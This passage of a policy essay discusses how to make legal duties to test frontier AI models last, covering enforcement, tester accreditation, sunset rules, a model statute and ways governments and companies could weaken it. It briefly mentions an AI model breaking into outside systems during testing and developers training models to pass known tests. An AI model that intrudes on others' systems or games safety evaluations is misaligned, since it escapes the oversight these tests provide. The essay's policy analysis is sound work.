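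Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a vague duty would attract many weak ones. Federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show that they were harmed, which is difficult before a model is released. The right to sue would work best for simple failures, such as a missing test report, and worst for disputes about whether a test was good enough.

Giving **several regulators** the power to enforce an evaluation duty protects it if one of them loses interest. Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, federally licensed verifiers would alert the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that opted in if a system posed an imminent threat, and any of these officials could go to court. A new president could then stop federal cases but not state ones. Unless the regulators accepted each other's tests, they would duplicate work and might make conflicting demands on developers.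 Congress could also end the arrangement by overriding state law.

**Automatic tightening** strengthens a duty after an incident, before attention fades. Under bank capital rules, for example, too many breaches by a trading model raise the bank's capital multiplier. Similarly, if an AI model broke into someone else's system during a test, a rule could require outsiders to approve the company's test environments until a year had passed without another break-in. The requirement would take effect without a new vote.

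A company would then have a stronger reason to hide an incident or argue that it didn't count. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, for example, didn't count under California's SB 53. A good trigger therefore depends on something the victim can see, such as entry into its systems, regardless of what the developer was doing at the time.

### Testers with careers to defend

Testers are more likely to report a fault if doing so won't end their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with specialist grades. They also propose a legal safe harbour for people who test AI in good faith, even if they have to break a company's terms of use to find a weakness. They cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results. Contractors and auditors would also need the protection that SB 53 gives to employees who report dangers.

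A recognised profession could also defend the duty later, as Patashnik's theory suggests. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) pointed out in July that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The wait until January 2028 gives that profession time to form, but also gives opponents time to remove the audit. A phased start would reduce both problems. Developers could publish their own tests within three months of the law's passage, and outside testers could take over once enough of them are accredited.

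Professionals also defend work that has stopped being useful, and AI auditors will have jobs and budgets to protect. That is a good reason to leave decisions about test methods to a body that auditors don't control.

### When lasting rules are bad rules

The main objection to these measures is that they could lock in bad tests. AI testing is young, and many of today's methods will look crude in five years. Anthropic dropped fixed tests from its safety policy because its best tests kept changing. A law that required a particular biology quiz might still require it after every model could pass, and developers would spend money on a test that gave them no useful information.

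The objection is strong against fixed methods but much weaker against a duty to test, because the need to know whether a model can help make a pathogen will outlast any particular test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

A law could also require proof that a new test is at least as good as the old one. Suppose a standards body keeps 50 models with planted faults, and the current test finds the faults in 35 of them. Any replacement would have to find at least as many, even if it cost less, but it could use a completely different method. Planted faults resemble dangers that people already know about, so the body would have to keep adding new ones.

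Legislators also have to decide what happens when time passes and nobody acts.

| Rule | If the legislature does nothing | Main strength | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The duty ends on a set date | Bad duties disappear | Good duties disappear in a deadlock |
| Scheduled review | The duty continues, and reviewers publish an assessment | Someone has to collect evidence | Politicians ignore it |
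| Continue unless replaced | The duty continues until a new one takes effect | No gap in protection | A bad duty lasts, or a weak one replaces it |

Roberta Romano's case for sunset clauses depends on legislators renewing laws worth keeping. Suppose that every five years there is a 40% chance that they want to keep a duty, a 20% chance that they want to end it and a 40% chance of deadlock. With a sunset clause, the duty is renewed twice with probability 0.4², or 16%. If it instead continues unless legislators repeal it, it lasts through the same two decisions with probability 0.8², or 64%. The US ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

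The best arrangement for AI is probably a duty to test that lasts until legislators replace it, with regular reviews and expiry dates on the test methods. If the standards body deadlocked or otherwise failed to renew a method, that method would expire, but testers would still have to test using the best one available.

### A model duty and how to weaken it

A short law based on these designs might read as follows.

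1. A company that spends over $200 million a year on training AI must have each new model tested before releasing it or letting it act on outside systems. The standards board may lower this threshold, but only the legislature may raise it.
2. The tests cover help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful actions against instructions. The board publishes methods and danger levels. Each method expires after two years unless the board renews it.
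3. The board randomly picks an accredited tester with no financial tie to the company and pays it from a levy on all covered companies. A second tester repeats part of every test.
4. A company may not release a model that crosses a danger level until the tester confirms a fix. The company may appeal to a court, which decides within 30 days while the ban stays in place.
5. A company that breaks these rules pays up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue. The regulator or any state attorney general may sue.
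6. The board publishes yearly results. Before it relaxes anything, it publishes its evidence and takes comments for 90 days. Independent reviewers assess the duty every three years, and it continues until the legislature replaces it.

| Feature | What a later government would have to do | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Pass a law to raise the threshold | Buy a trained model from a firm below the threshold |
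| What is tested | Appoint new board members, publish evidence for easier tests, take comments for 90 days and win any lawsuit | Train its models to do well on the known tests |
| Who tests | Accredit lenient firms one by one, or pass a law that lets companies choose | Offer testers well-paid jobs, or delay their access to the model |
| What a bad result triggers | Pass a law to end the ban, or have the board raise the danger levels after taking comments | Win its appeal, or persuade the tester to accept a weak fix |
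| What happens to those who do not comply | Tell the regulator to stop suing, then pass a law to stop the states as well | Pay the fine, or settle for less |

The Fed's April 2026 letter lowered the bank guidance's scores on four of the five features in one day. A government that controlled the legislature could still repeal this law with one bill, but it would have to do so in public, and its critics would have several years of test results available to them.

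A government without the votes to change the law would try to weaken it through appointments to the board. Suppose the board has six members with six-year terms, and one term ends each year. A new president would then need four years to appoint a majority, but could do it in a week if the law let the president dismiss members early. Accreditation needs similar protection, because accrediting a few lenient firms would weaken the tests even if the law stayed the same.

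Companies would probably try to get around the first clause first. A developer could have a small firm train a model for $150 million and then buy it, so the law would have to cover bought models as well. Training a model to pass the tests is harder to prevent, so the board would need to keep some tests secret and change them often.
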